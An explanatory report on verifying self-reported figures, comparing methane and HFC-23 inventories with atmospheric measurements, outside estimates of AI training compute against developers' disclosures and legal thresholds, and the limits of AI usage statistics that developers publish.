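Here e₀ is the inventory's figure and s₀ its uncertainty, m is the measured methane above background and s its uncertainty, and w is the rise in the reading for each tonne emitted per hour. The solution is

e = e₀ + a × (m/w − e₀), where a = s₀² / (s₀² + (s/w)²).

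The readings alone would imply emissions of m/w, and a is the weight that they receive, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the inventory puts a region's emissions at 100 tonnes an hour, give or take 50. Each tonne an hour raises the average reading by 0.1 parts per billion, and the readings are 16 parts per billion above background, give or take 2.5. The readings alone imply 160 tonnes an hour, give or take 25. The weight given to the readings, a, is therefore 50² ÷ (50² + 25²) = 0.8, and the combined estimate is 100 + 0.8 × (160 − 100) = 148 tonnes an hour.

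The estimate therefore depends partly on the inventory it is meant to check. If the inventory is too low, the estimate will be somewhat too low as well. The estimate also understates changes over time. If true emissions fall by 10 tonnes an hour and the starting figure stays the same, the estimate falls by only 8. In the national study, the corresponding weights ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, with oil, gas and coal at the top of the range.

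### What the instruments can resolve

An instrument fine enough to pick out a single leaking tank covers much less ground than a coarse one, which can cover a continent every day. The table compares TROPOMI with two instruments built for oil and gas regions: the satellite MethaneSAT (*Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing*, 2026) and its airborne forerunner, MethaneAIR. For *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (2026), MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues flew MethaneAIR on a jet at about 12 km.

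| Instrument | Size of one reading on the ground | Area covered | Emissions it can resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | 5.5 × 7 km | The world, daily | States, oil fields, areas about 25 km across |
| MethaneSAT | About 110 × 400 m | Targets about 220 km across | Whole oil and gas basins, some individual plumes |
| MethaneAIR | About 10 m | About 10,000 km² in two hours | 1 km squares, single plumes above about 200 kg an hour |

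Instruments on towers cover less ground but run continuously. *Declining methane emissions and steady, high leakage rates observed over multiple years* used tower readings to track emissions from Utah's Uinta basin, an oil and gas region, for several years. Emissions fell, but the share of gas that leaked stayed high, so the decline was not a sign of better-sealed equipment.

Aircraft surveys are brief and take place by day, and emissions also vary with the season. *Seasonality and Declining Intensity of Methane Emissions from the Permian* (2025) found that emissions in the Permian, a large oil basin in Texas and New Mexico, were on average 50% higher in winter than in summer, perhaps because equipment separates gas from oil less efficiently in the cold. A team that surveyed the basin in summer and again the following winter could report a 50% rise even if annual emissions had not changed.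 MacKay and colleagues flew between June and October 2023, so their measurements may understate the yearly average in places with a similar seasonal pattern.

The settings of an inversion can affect its results as much as the readings do. Estrada and colleagues ran 42 versions with different assumptions about errors, and their estimates for American oil and gas ranged from 10.3 to 15.0 million tonnes of methane a year. They put the Permian at 2.7 million tonnes a year. The seasonality study used the same satellite instrument and software but estimated 4.0 million for almost the same years. The level is therefore uncertain by nearly half, but both studies found little change in Permian emissions over time, so the trend seems not to depend on the choice of method.

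Dividing the total among sources adds another error. If a landfill and a gas plant are in the same map square and only the plant's emissions rise, step 5 will attribute part of the increase to the landfill.

### Two national studies of oil and gas methane

*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) estimated national emissions by scaling up measurements of whole sites. Most of these measurements were taken downwind, often with little or no warning to the operator. The paper compared its results with aircraft estimates for nine producing areas that supplied about 30% of American gas. The two methods differed by 11% on average, which was within the margin of error.

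The national total estimated from measurements for 2015 was 13 million tonnes of methane, or 2.3% of the gas that the industry produced. The total in EPA's inventory was 8.1 million tonnes. Most of the difference came from production sites, where the estimate from measurements was 7.6 million tonnes and the inventory figure was 3.5 million.

*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., *Nature*, 2024) combined 15 aircraft surveys of plumes from individual sites in six regions. These regions produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. Aircraft miss small leaks, so the study simulated those from ground measurements and added them. Losses ranged from 0.75% of gas production in one region to 9.63% in another, with a weighted average of 2.95%, roughly three times the rate in the national inventory.

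The six regions lean towards oil, and oil producers without enough pipelines often burn or release the gas that comes up with it. Multiplying the whole national inventory by three would therefore be a mistake. A larger multiple also doesn't necessarily mean a higher loss rate. MacKay and colleagues found oil and gas emissions about five times EPA's figure in areas with 70% of onshore production, but the loss rate there was only 1.6%. Dividing each loss rate by its multiple gives an official rate of about 1% for Sherwin's comparison and 0.3% for MacKay's. The multiple evidently depends a great deal on which official figure is used.

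### Why the reports came out too low

*Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production* explains that the inventory scales up measurements of events such as well completions and of parts such as valves and seals. Emission factors of this kind suit equipment that works as designed, but the largest releases usually come from malfunctioning equipment.

Sherwin and colleagues found that in 11 of the 15 surveys, between 0.05% and 1.66% of well sites produced at least half of all well-site emissions. Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that bringing roughly 1% of sites under control would deal with about half the problem. A measurement campaign that visits a few hundred sites can easily miss all the worst ones, and its estimate of the country's average leak rate will then be too low.

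Suppose 990 sites out of 1,000 each leak 1 kg an hour and the other 10 each leak 100 kg an hour. The true average is just under 2 kg an hour. A team that measures 50 sites at random has about a 60% chance of missing every large leak, and will then report an average of 1 kg, about half the true figure. Better instruments would not help much, because the error comes from which sites the team happened to visit.

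The same gap appeared when researchers built up a regional total from individual components. Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, simulated emissions from every component on gas production sites in the Barnett Shale in Texas. Their total was only two-thirds of the total from site measurements. Some routine operations release a lot of gas at once, but they happen less than a tenth as often as needed to explain the large plumes, which left malfunctions as the remaining explanation.

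Alvarez and colleagues reached the same conclusion nationally. When they replaced the inventory's old factors with recent component measurements, estimated production emissions changed by only about 10%, so outdated factors could not explain a twofold gap. They also cited an infrared survey of about 8,000 production sites, in which 90% of the visible plumes came from hatches and vents on storage tanks. None came from pneumatic controllers or ordinary equipment leaks, the two largest sources in EPA's inventory.

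Measuring a valve directly requires the operator's permission, which may add to the bias because operators with clean sites are probably more willing to give it. Their staff may also fix problems before the visitors arrive. The size of this effect is hard to determine, which is one reason Alvarez and colleagues relied mainly on downwind measurements. They also considered whether daytime sampling might make aircraft estimates too high and judged this unlikely to explain the gap.

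Companies have responded partly with pledges. According to the operator of MethaneSAT, 56 have signed a charter that aims for near-zero methane emissions by 2030, and some have joined the voluntary Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, which asks its members to measure their emissions. ExxonMobil helped pay for the national study by Estrada and colleagues, and one of the company's employees is a co-author. Alvarez and several of his colleagues worked for EDF, which campaigns for tighter methane rules. The two groups had different backers and methods, but both estimated emissions at a little over 60% above EPA's estimate.

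The industry's supporters also point to progress. World Oil's *Permian methane emissions dropped 26% in 2023 from previous year* (2024) described an S&P Global analysis in which emissions fell even as production grew. But the satellite record shows little change from year to year between 2019 and 2023. A two-year comparison is weak evidence of a trend when a few large leaks can change the total.

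### Whether the gap is shrinking

The relative gap between measured and reported emissions looks much the same as it did a decade ago. Estrada and colleagues put oil and gas emissions at 12.5 million tonnes a year for 2019 to 2024. The University of Maryland's replacement for EPA's inventory lists 7.7 million for the same years, so the measured figure is 62% higher. Alvarez and colleagues found a gap of 63% for 2015. The match is partly luck, because the methods differ and compilers revise inventories, but it is still hard to reconcile with any large improvement in the reported figures.

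Estrada and colleagues also compared the trends, which are more informative because they come from one method applied to every year.

| Change per year, 2019–2024 | Inventory | Measured from space |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | −3.5% (± 0.6) | −1.1% (± 0.9) |
| Coal | −2.7% (± 1.2) | −2.3% (± 1.3) |
| Livestock | −1.2% (± 0.2) | +1.8% (± 1.3) |
| All human sources | −1.8% (± 0.3) | 0.0% (± 1.0) |

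For oil and gas, both sources show a decline, but the inventory's is steeper, at about 16% over five years compared with 5% in the measurements. At those rates, the reporting ratio, k, would have dropped by about 12%, and the relative gap between the two sources would have widened. The difference between the trends is only a little more than twice its standard error, so it could still be due to chance.

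The inversion may account for some of the difference. It used EPA's 2020 figures as the starting point for every later year, so its results understate any real change, as in the one-region example above. With a weight of about 0.7, a measured fall of 1.1% could correspond to a true fall of perhaps 1.5%, which would still be less than half the rate in the inventory.

For coal, the satellite estimates and the inventory agree closely. The livestock estimate is less certain, because the increase comes from a single year, 2024, and the inventory's cattle figures are based on animal counts, not company reports. For landfills, the inventory shows a decline that the satellite data do not. Estrada and colleagues cite earlier work that traces this decline to a change in the model used to calculate landfill emissions. EPA's new methane rule could create the same kind of break in the oil and gas data.

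Companies and governments often prefer to track intensity, the methane emitted per unit of gas produced. Intensity across American oil and gas fell from 2.3% to 1.9% between 2019 and 2024. In the Permian it fell from 5.2% to 3.2% between 2019 and 2023 while emissions hardly changed, because production surged. Falling intensity can be a sign of better management, but warming depends on total emissions. Intensity is also unsuitable for comparing some regions. Johnson, Conrad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Methane by the Numbers* that dividing all the methane by gas production alone gives an oil field that sells almost no gas an intensity approaching infinity.

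### The loss of MethaneSAT

MethaneSAT was meant to follow these trends around the world. EDF led the project, and the satellite reached orbit in March 2024. It cost $88 million, and its donors included Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the government of New Zealand (Webb, 2025, *Satellite tracking oil and gas emissions goes dark*). The satellite stopped responding on 20 June 2025, and engineers tried nearly 400 times over three weeks to restore contact. In an investigation published by MethaneSAT, the operator traced the failure to either the flight computer or the power system but could not establish the specific cause.

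In about a year, the satellite collected more than 221 scenes from 45 regions that produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. Overall, emissions were 50% higher than in two widely used inventories. They were three times the inventory estimates in basins where gas provides at least 20% of the energy produced, but 30% below them in basins that produce mostly oil. A single correction factor would therefore make the inventories less accurate in some places.

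A year of data can show the level of emissions but not the trend, and even the level needs careful interpretation. *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Benmergui, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) covers six basins with 33 overpasses. A referee for the journal asked how well so few could represent a whole year, and objected that the split between oil and gas and other sources depended on existing inventories. More overpasses would have dealt with the first objection, but MethaneSAT is no longer operating. Outside measurement can stop, just as a company's reports can, and a successor with a different instrument can't have the period of overlap with MethaneSAT that it would need.

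### HFC-23: a reported fall and a measured rise

Methane reports gave the wrong level of emissions and perhaps the wrong rate of decline. HFC-23 is a more serious case. Factories create it as a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about as much as 14,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can capture and destroy it. China and India, which made 75% of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, started programs to do so in 2015 and reported large cuts in emissions.

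World emissions of HFC-23 are unusually easy to check. Almost all of the gas comes from factories, and it stays in the atmosphere for more than two centuries, so nearly everything they release accumulates. One part per trillion of HFC-23 in the atmosphere weighs about 12,500 tonnes, so if the concentration rises by that much in a year, factories must have emitted at least that weight. Researchers can estimate this from measurements at a few stations far from any factory, without starting from an inventory.

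*Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) compared reported cuts with emissions estimated from air measurements. The reported cuts should have lowered world emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Instead emissions rose, and in 2018 they reached 15,900 tonnes, the highest in the record. Since actual emissions had not fallen, the reporting ratio, k, must have dropped by at least 87% in three years, and anyone relying on the reports would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

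The world total could not show who was responsible. Either factories had not made the cuts that governments reported, or somebody was producing HCFC-22 in secret. In *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015*, Park and colleagues (2023) used readings from Gosan, a South Korean station that often receives air from China. They estimated that eastern China's emissions grew from 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 in 2019. From 2015 to 2019, the region accounted for about half of the worldwide mismatch. After comparing their estimates with information on HCFC-22 production, they judged that ineffective controls at known factories were a more likely cause than secret factories.

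Emissions of HFC-23, one of the gases limited by an international agreement called the Kigali Amendment, have since begun to fall. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam et al., 2024) estimates that they peaked at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and had fallen to 14,000 tonnes by 2023. The decline started later and was far smaller than the reports had implied.

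### When outside measurement works

Outsiders could detect the HFC-23 error because the gas escaped into air that crosses borders. Medicine sales leave no trace in the atmosphere, so nobody can check IQVIA's figures by measuring the air.

Researchers must also be able to tell an industry's emissions from other releases of the same substance. HFC-23 comes almost entirely from one kind of factory. Methane also comes from cattle, landfills and wetlands, so researchers have to estimate how much of what they measure comes from each source. Carbon dioxide is harder still, because traffic and homes release it, while forests and soils both release and absorb it. However, outside checks are needed less for carbon dioxide from fuel than for leaking methane.

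Measuring the air without the emitter's consent removes the bias towards clean sites and days when operators take more care. Satellites, vans on public roads and research stations in neighbouring countries can all do this. To show a trend, the measurements must also continue for years, using the same method in the same seasons and preferably the same instrument.

Even when all of this holds, researchers still need industry records to work out who emitted the gas and why. Park and colleagues needed production figures to judge whether failed controls or secret factories explained the emissions. Estrada and colleagues took production data for individual oil fields from Enverus, a data vendor, and used EPA's map of sources to separate emissions from gas wells and cattle. That map drew partly on companies' reports and only went up to 2020. If EPA ends most facility reporting, satellites can still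 detect a rise in methane over Texas, but researchers will have to use an increasingly old map to assign it to wells, pipelines or landfills.

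## Training compute of AI models: disclosure and outside estimates

Training an AI model releases nothing that outsiders can sample the way they can sample gas from a plant. Most leading developers have stopped publishing their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The public figures are therefore mostly independent estimates, even though Europe, California and New York use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. In December 2026, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below the American threshold, and that outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute.

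### A first filter for regulation

Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and Epoch AI describes training compute as a useful proxy for capabilities. Developers know roughly how much compute they plan to use before training starts, but can test the model's abilities only later. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using training compute as a first filter. Developers would notify regulators of models above a threshold, evaluators would test those models, and the results would help determine which safeguards to require. Regulators would update the threshold over time and combine it with other measures.

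The EU AI Act sets its training compute threshold at 10^25 operations. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Act's safety requirements apply to any frontier company that has used at least that much compute to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. *California SB 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26.

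### What developers report and publish

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the training-compute threshold. The developer must also record the model's training compute in technical documentation, which the AI Office can request but the public does not see.

SB 53 does not require developers to report a compute figure. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California collects no regular data on the number of operations used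 in training, so it relies on each developer to determine whether a model exceeds the law's threshold. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Developers used to publish much more about how they trained their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the amount of training text and the total compute, 3.14 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI withheld all three from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Meta still published full figures for Llama 3.1 in 2024, including 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest version. The pretraining loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 are no substitute for compute figures, because a better training method can lower the loss without extra compute.

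### Estimating from the size of the model

The first method needs the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts during training, and the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula should include only these "active" parameters.

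A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the EU threshold. An outsider who mistook the model's total of 800 billion parameters for its active count would get 9.6 × 10^25, eight times too high. If the model had only 50 billion active parameters, it would need 6 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold.

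The formula works well with the right inputs. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, which matches Meta's figure, although Meta may have used the same formula. But the formula covers only the tokens counted. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, needs more compute, which outsiders have to guess separately.

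### Estimating from the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and recovering from failures. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days.

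1. 50,000 × 10^15 gives a combined peak of 5 × 10^19 operations a second.
2. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second.
3. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 1.6 × 10^26.

This run is above the California threshold, but changing one guess can be enough to put it below.

| Guess that changes | Training compute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 × 10^26 |
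| 30,000 chips instead of 50,000 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation of 25% instead of 40% | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| 60 days instead of 90 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Peak speed of 2 × 10^15 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Small errors also compound when they are in the same direction. Assuming 40,000 chips, 35% utilisation and 75 days gives a total of 9.1 × 10^25 operations. Assuming 60,000 chips, 45% utilisation and 105 days gives 2.4 × 10^26, almost three times as much, although none of these guesses is far from the original.

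The last row of the table is about number formats. A chip can typically perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of their precision, so the same chips running for the same time can produce twice the total counted under the law. An outsider who knows the exact number of chips and days, but not the number format, can therefore still be wrong by a factor of two.

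Llama 3.1 is one of the few large models that both methods can be used on. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for the largest version. At 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 17% above the figure from the first method. The two results are close because Meta published the inputs.

### Anthropic's statement

Anthropic's staff can directly count the operations used to train its models. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, posted the same disclosure on X and added that many of the models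 had used far less.

Kaplan argues that better training methods have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, so a model's total compute has become a poor guide to what it can do. He thinks a developer could even stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it.

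The statement gives an upper limit for most of the models but no figure for any of them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) reported McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from public information, pointed out in the same discussion that because the statement covers only "most" of the models, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26.

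Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He based this partly on the economics of serving the model, since a larger model costs more to run. After the statement, he reconsidered his inputs and thought he had overestimated how efficiently Anthropic's servers ran. The final row below applies the first formula to his figures for parameters and tokens.

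| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov reduced the number of parameters by less than a third and halved the number of tokens per parameter, which together cut the estimate by three-quarters. An estimator who assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter multiplies by the number of parameters twice, once for the model's size and once for the amount of text, so halving the model's size cuts the estimate to a quarter.

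Nesov chose the new inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, so the revised guess does not confirm it. Other combinations would fit equally well, such as a larger model trained on less text.

A low compute figure makes Anthropic look efficient to investors and puts more of its models outside the state laws. But 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic has since June 2026 called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which would bring many of those models back under the laws. That makes it less likely that the company understated its compute to escape regulation. The figure is still the company's own, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it.

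Such a check would need the company's training logs. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The same reason could apply to details of training runs. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators could compare the logs with the public statement, if the company lets them publish the result.

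### Published trends and forecasts

The published trend in compute is too steep if outsiders have overestimated by a growing factor. Suppose a public series rises from 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 to 3 × 10^26 in 2026, which is growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the first figure is right and the second is four times the true value, compute actually grew by a factor of only about 1.6 a year.

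Kaplan's explanation gives some reason to expect the error in outside estimates to grow. When training methods improve quickly, an outsider who assumes that a better model needed a proportionately larger training run will overestimate its compute by more each year. But the 10^26 limit applies only to Anthropic's 2026 models, so it cannot show how the error has changed or whether estimates for other developers have the same problem.

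Errors in estimates of training compute also carry over into forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI publishes similar projections with 80% confidence intervals, which reflect uncertainty about the price and performance of chips, the length of training runs, and how developers divide compute among models. If the estimates for existing models were all too high, the forecast could be too high, and these intervals would probably not reflect that error.

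Epoch AI warns that its projections probably undercount models once a threshold is well below the compute used to train frontier models, because models trained with less compute are less likely to be publicly documented or to meet its criteria for notable models. A count of models above 10^25 FLOP could therefore miss a growing share of them as smaller companies begin to train models above that threshold.

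As compute gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will cross a fixed threshold. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic wants to lower it, which would address a different problem, because the most efficient developers may build very capable models below the threshold. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 have the same effect as roughly tripling compute. If so, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations now needs only about 10^26.

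Even a perfect record of training compute could give the wrong trend in risk, as accurate tar measurements did for cigarettes. Anthropic scores its models on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 169.9, and the later Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is the earlier model with further training, in which case the improvement would not appear in a count of new large training runs.

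### Which duties apply below 10^26

SB 53 defines developers and models separately, and Anthropic's statement affects the two definitions differently. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, including a developer that intends to pass 10^26 operations but has not yet done so. One such training run is enough, even if the company never releases the model. Anthropic therefore remains subject to the law if its largest model is above the threshold, even if all its others are below it.

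The main duties, however, apply to individual models. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The duty to report critical safety incidents also covers only frontier models, and the law merely encourages reports about others. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from both duties, even if it were more capable than a competitor's model trained with twice as many.

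Under the law, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. Developers therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. If a new model is built on an old one, the old model's compute also counts toward the new model's total. To compare Anthropic's totals with the legal definition, outsiders would need to know whether the company counts the earlier model's compute in the same way.

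The definition does not mention compute used for experiments or for running other models to produce training data, both of which Kaplan lists as major uses. If a company trains a very large model, keeps it for internal use, and uses its answers to train a smaller one for sale, the large model may be over the threshold and the small one under it. In that case, the company would not have to publish a transparency report for either, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. It would still have to send the state summaries of the risks from using the large model internally if its revenue is above $500 million.

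The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute meets the first criterion well but is hard for outsiders to verify. The department closed its call for public comments in June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

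Other proposals would reduce dependence on the threshold. The Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing at every stage of training (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Testers with access to a company's systems could also check its count of operations.

Errors in estimating the largest models' compute would matter less with a lower threshold. If an outsider estimates 3 × 10^26 for a model that used 7 × 10^25, SB 53 would wrongly appear to cover the model, but the error makes no difference under the EU Act because both numbers are above 10^25. With a lower threshold, the uncertain cases would be smaller models, many of them from companies that attract less scrutiny.

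### Chips, buildings and accounts

Outsiders can also look for physical and financial traces of computing, such as chip sales, which give a rough ceiling on what all developers together can use. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so total sales are of little use for estimating any one company's share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole, so growth in world chip sales understates the growth of their compute.

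Satellite images show new data centres and their cooling equipment, from which analysts can estimate how much power a site can use. A site that can draw 100 megawatts could power about 71,000 chips if each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts. If all of them were used for a single training run for 90 days at the speed and utilisation used earlier, they would perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. However, some may be used to answer customers' questions instead, and satellite images don't show the difference. A developer can also spread one run over several sites.

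Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth per year. This is good evidence that companies can train much larger models, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they do not always use the capacity to do so.

Spending is harder to hide once a company sells shares to the public, because securities law requires it to publish accounts and penalises material misstatements. Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

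These figures are better suited to tracking a trend than most of the others, because a listed company must keep reporting and must disclose significant changes in its accounting. But they are in dollars, and the price of computing changes. If spending quadruples in a year and the price of an operation falls by 30%, the number of operations rises nearly sixfold.

Individual training runs also become harder to estimate from the accounts as the company grows. Suppose an hour on one chip costs $2. At the speed and utilisation used earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. That would have been roughly a third of Anthropic's compute spending in 2023, so the total for that year would have put a fairly tight limit on the size of its largest run. In the third quarter of 2026, the same run would have been about 1.4% of spending, and the company could have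 trained many such models or none without a visible change in the total.

Anthropic's published figures on how it allocates its compute could help separate training from other uses. But the company provides this breakdown voluntarily, so an estimate of training compute that used it would rest partly on figures that securities law does not require.

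## AI usage figures published by the developers

The harm an AI model can do depends on how people use it as well as how its developer trained it. Most of the evidence on use is in private conversations on the developers' servers, which outsiders cannot read. Anthropic and OpenAI publish statistics on these conversations, and in 2026 both also released figures on how their own staff use AI agents. Each company chooses the sample, the categories and which results to publish. Its products also change so quickly that a shift in the figures can reflect a change in what the company counts rather than in how people use AI.

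### From a private conversation to a percentage

A developer turns conversations into a published figure in five steps:

1. The company draws a random sample. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models, used to rely on seven days of conversations per edition. Since the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) has sampled a slice of conversations every day.
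2. The company anonymises the transcripts.
3. An AI model sorts each transcript into categories. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic asked Claude itself set questions about each one, such as whether the user wanted help with work, education or something personal.
4. The company adds up the answers and merges or drops very small groups, which could otherwise reveal what one person had asked.
5. The company decides which totals to release.

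Leaving out a product lowers coverage, c. A classifier that misses some conversations and wrongly includes others changes the reporting ratio, k.

Classifier errors matter most for rare uses, which include many of the risky ones. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT found that 1.9% of conversations were about relationships, feelings or personal reflections, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, although other research had concluded that therapy was a core use of chatbots. Suppose the true share of some category is 1%, and a classifier finds 90% of those conversations but also wrongly includes 1% of all the others. The published share would be 0.90% + 0.99%, or about 1.9%. If a better classifier halved the false matches, the published share would fall by about a quarter, to 1.4%, even though actual use had not changed.

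A risky use of AI can grow even when its share of messages, correctly reported, falls. If the share falls from 1.9% to 1.5% while the total number of messages doubles, the number of messages involving that use rises by 58%.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

In the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic found that 93% of conversations produced an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Anthropic also linked about 9,700 survey replies to samples of the respondents' sessions. Close to 60% of respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year.

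Daily sampling fixes a weakness in the older editions. On 14 April, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a seven-day sample that included that date would have greatly exaggerated them. The release of a new model can also distort a short sample. The January edition used conversations from November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and the March edition used conversations from 5 to 12 February, when Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6. Some of the difference between the two editions could come from people trying out a new model.

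The index is better at describing common uses than rare ones. The January edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found more than 3,000 kinds of task. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, so the others averaged about 0.025% each, or 250 conversations in a sample of a million. A dangerous use could grow quickly and still be too small to appear in the published figures.

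In *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI described its 2025 research as the largest study of consumer use to date. A vendor aggregated data on 130,000 users of individual plans in a secure "data clean room", which lets analysts see combined results without seeing anyone's records. The study's successor, *Signals individual data* (2026), samples messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It sorts them by topic, whether they concern work, and whether the user is asking for information, wants a task done or is expressing feelings. It covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, leaving out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably understate business and technical use as a result.

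Outsiders can download both companies' aggregated figures to redraw charts or compare months, but they cannot reclassify the underlying conversations, so they cannot measure the classifier's error. They can reclassify public collections of conversations, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that these lean towards casual use.

In a pilot earlier that year, three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data for them, and the groups analysed the results independently. Anthropic did not control the questions, but the groups still depended on it to draw the sample and run the classification correctly.

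### Changes in products and customers

In the 2025 study, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* suggested that a different kind of person might have started using it. New users alone could produce a shift of this size. For example, if existing users send 100 messages, 47 of them for work, and new users send another 150, 20 of them for work, then the work share falls from 47% to 27% (67 of 250 messages), even though existing users have not changed how they use ChatGPT.

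OpenAI's researchers tested this explanation by following groups of users who had joined at the same time, and attributed most of the shift to changes within those groups. But those changes could also occur if employers bought business accounts and their staff moved their work questions there, keeping their old accounts for personal ones. The work questions would then disappear from the data, even though the same people were still asking them.

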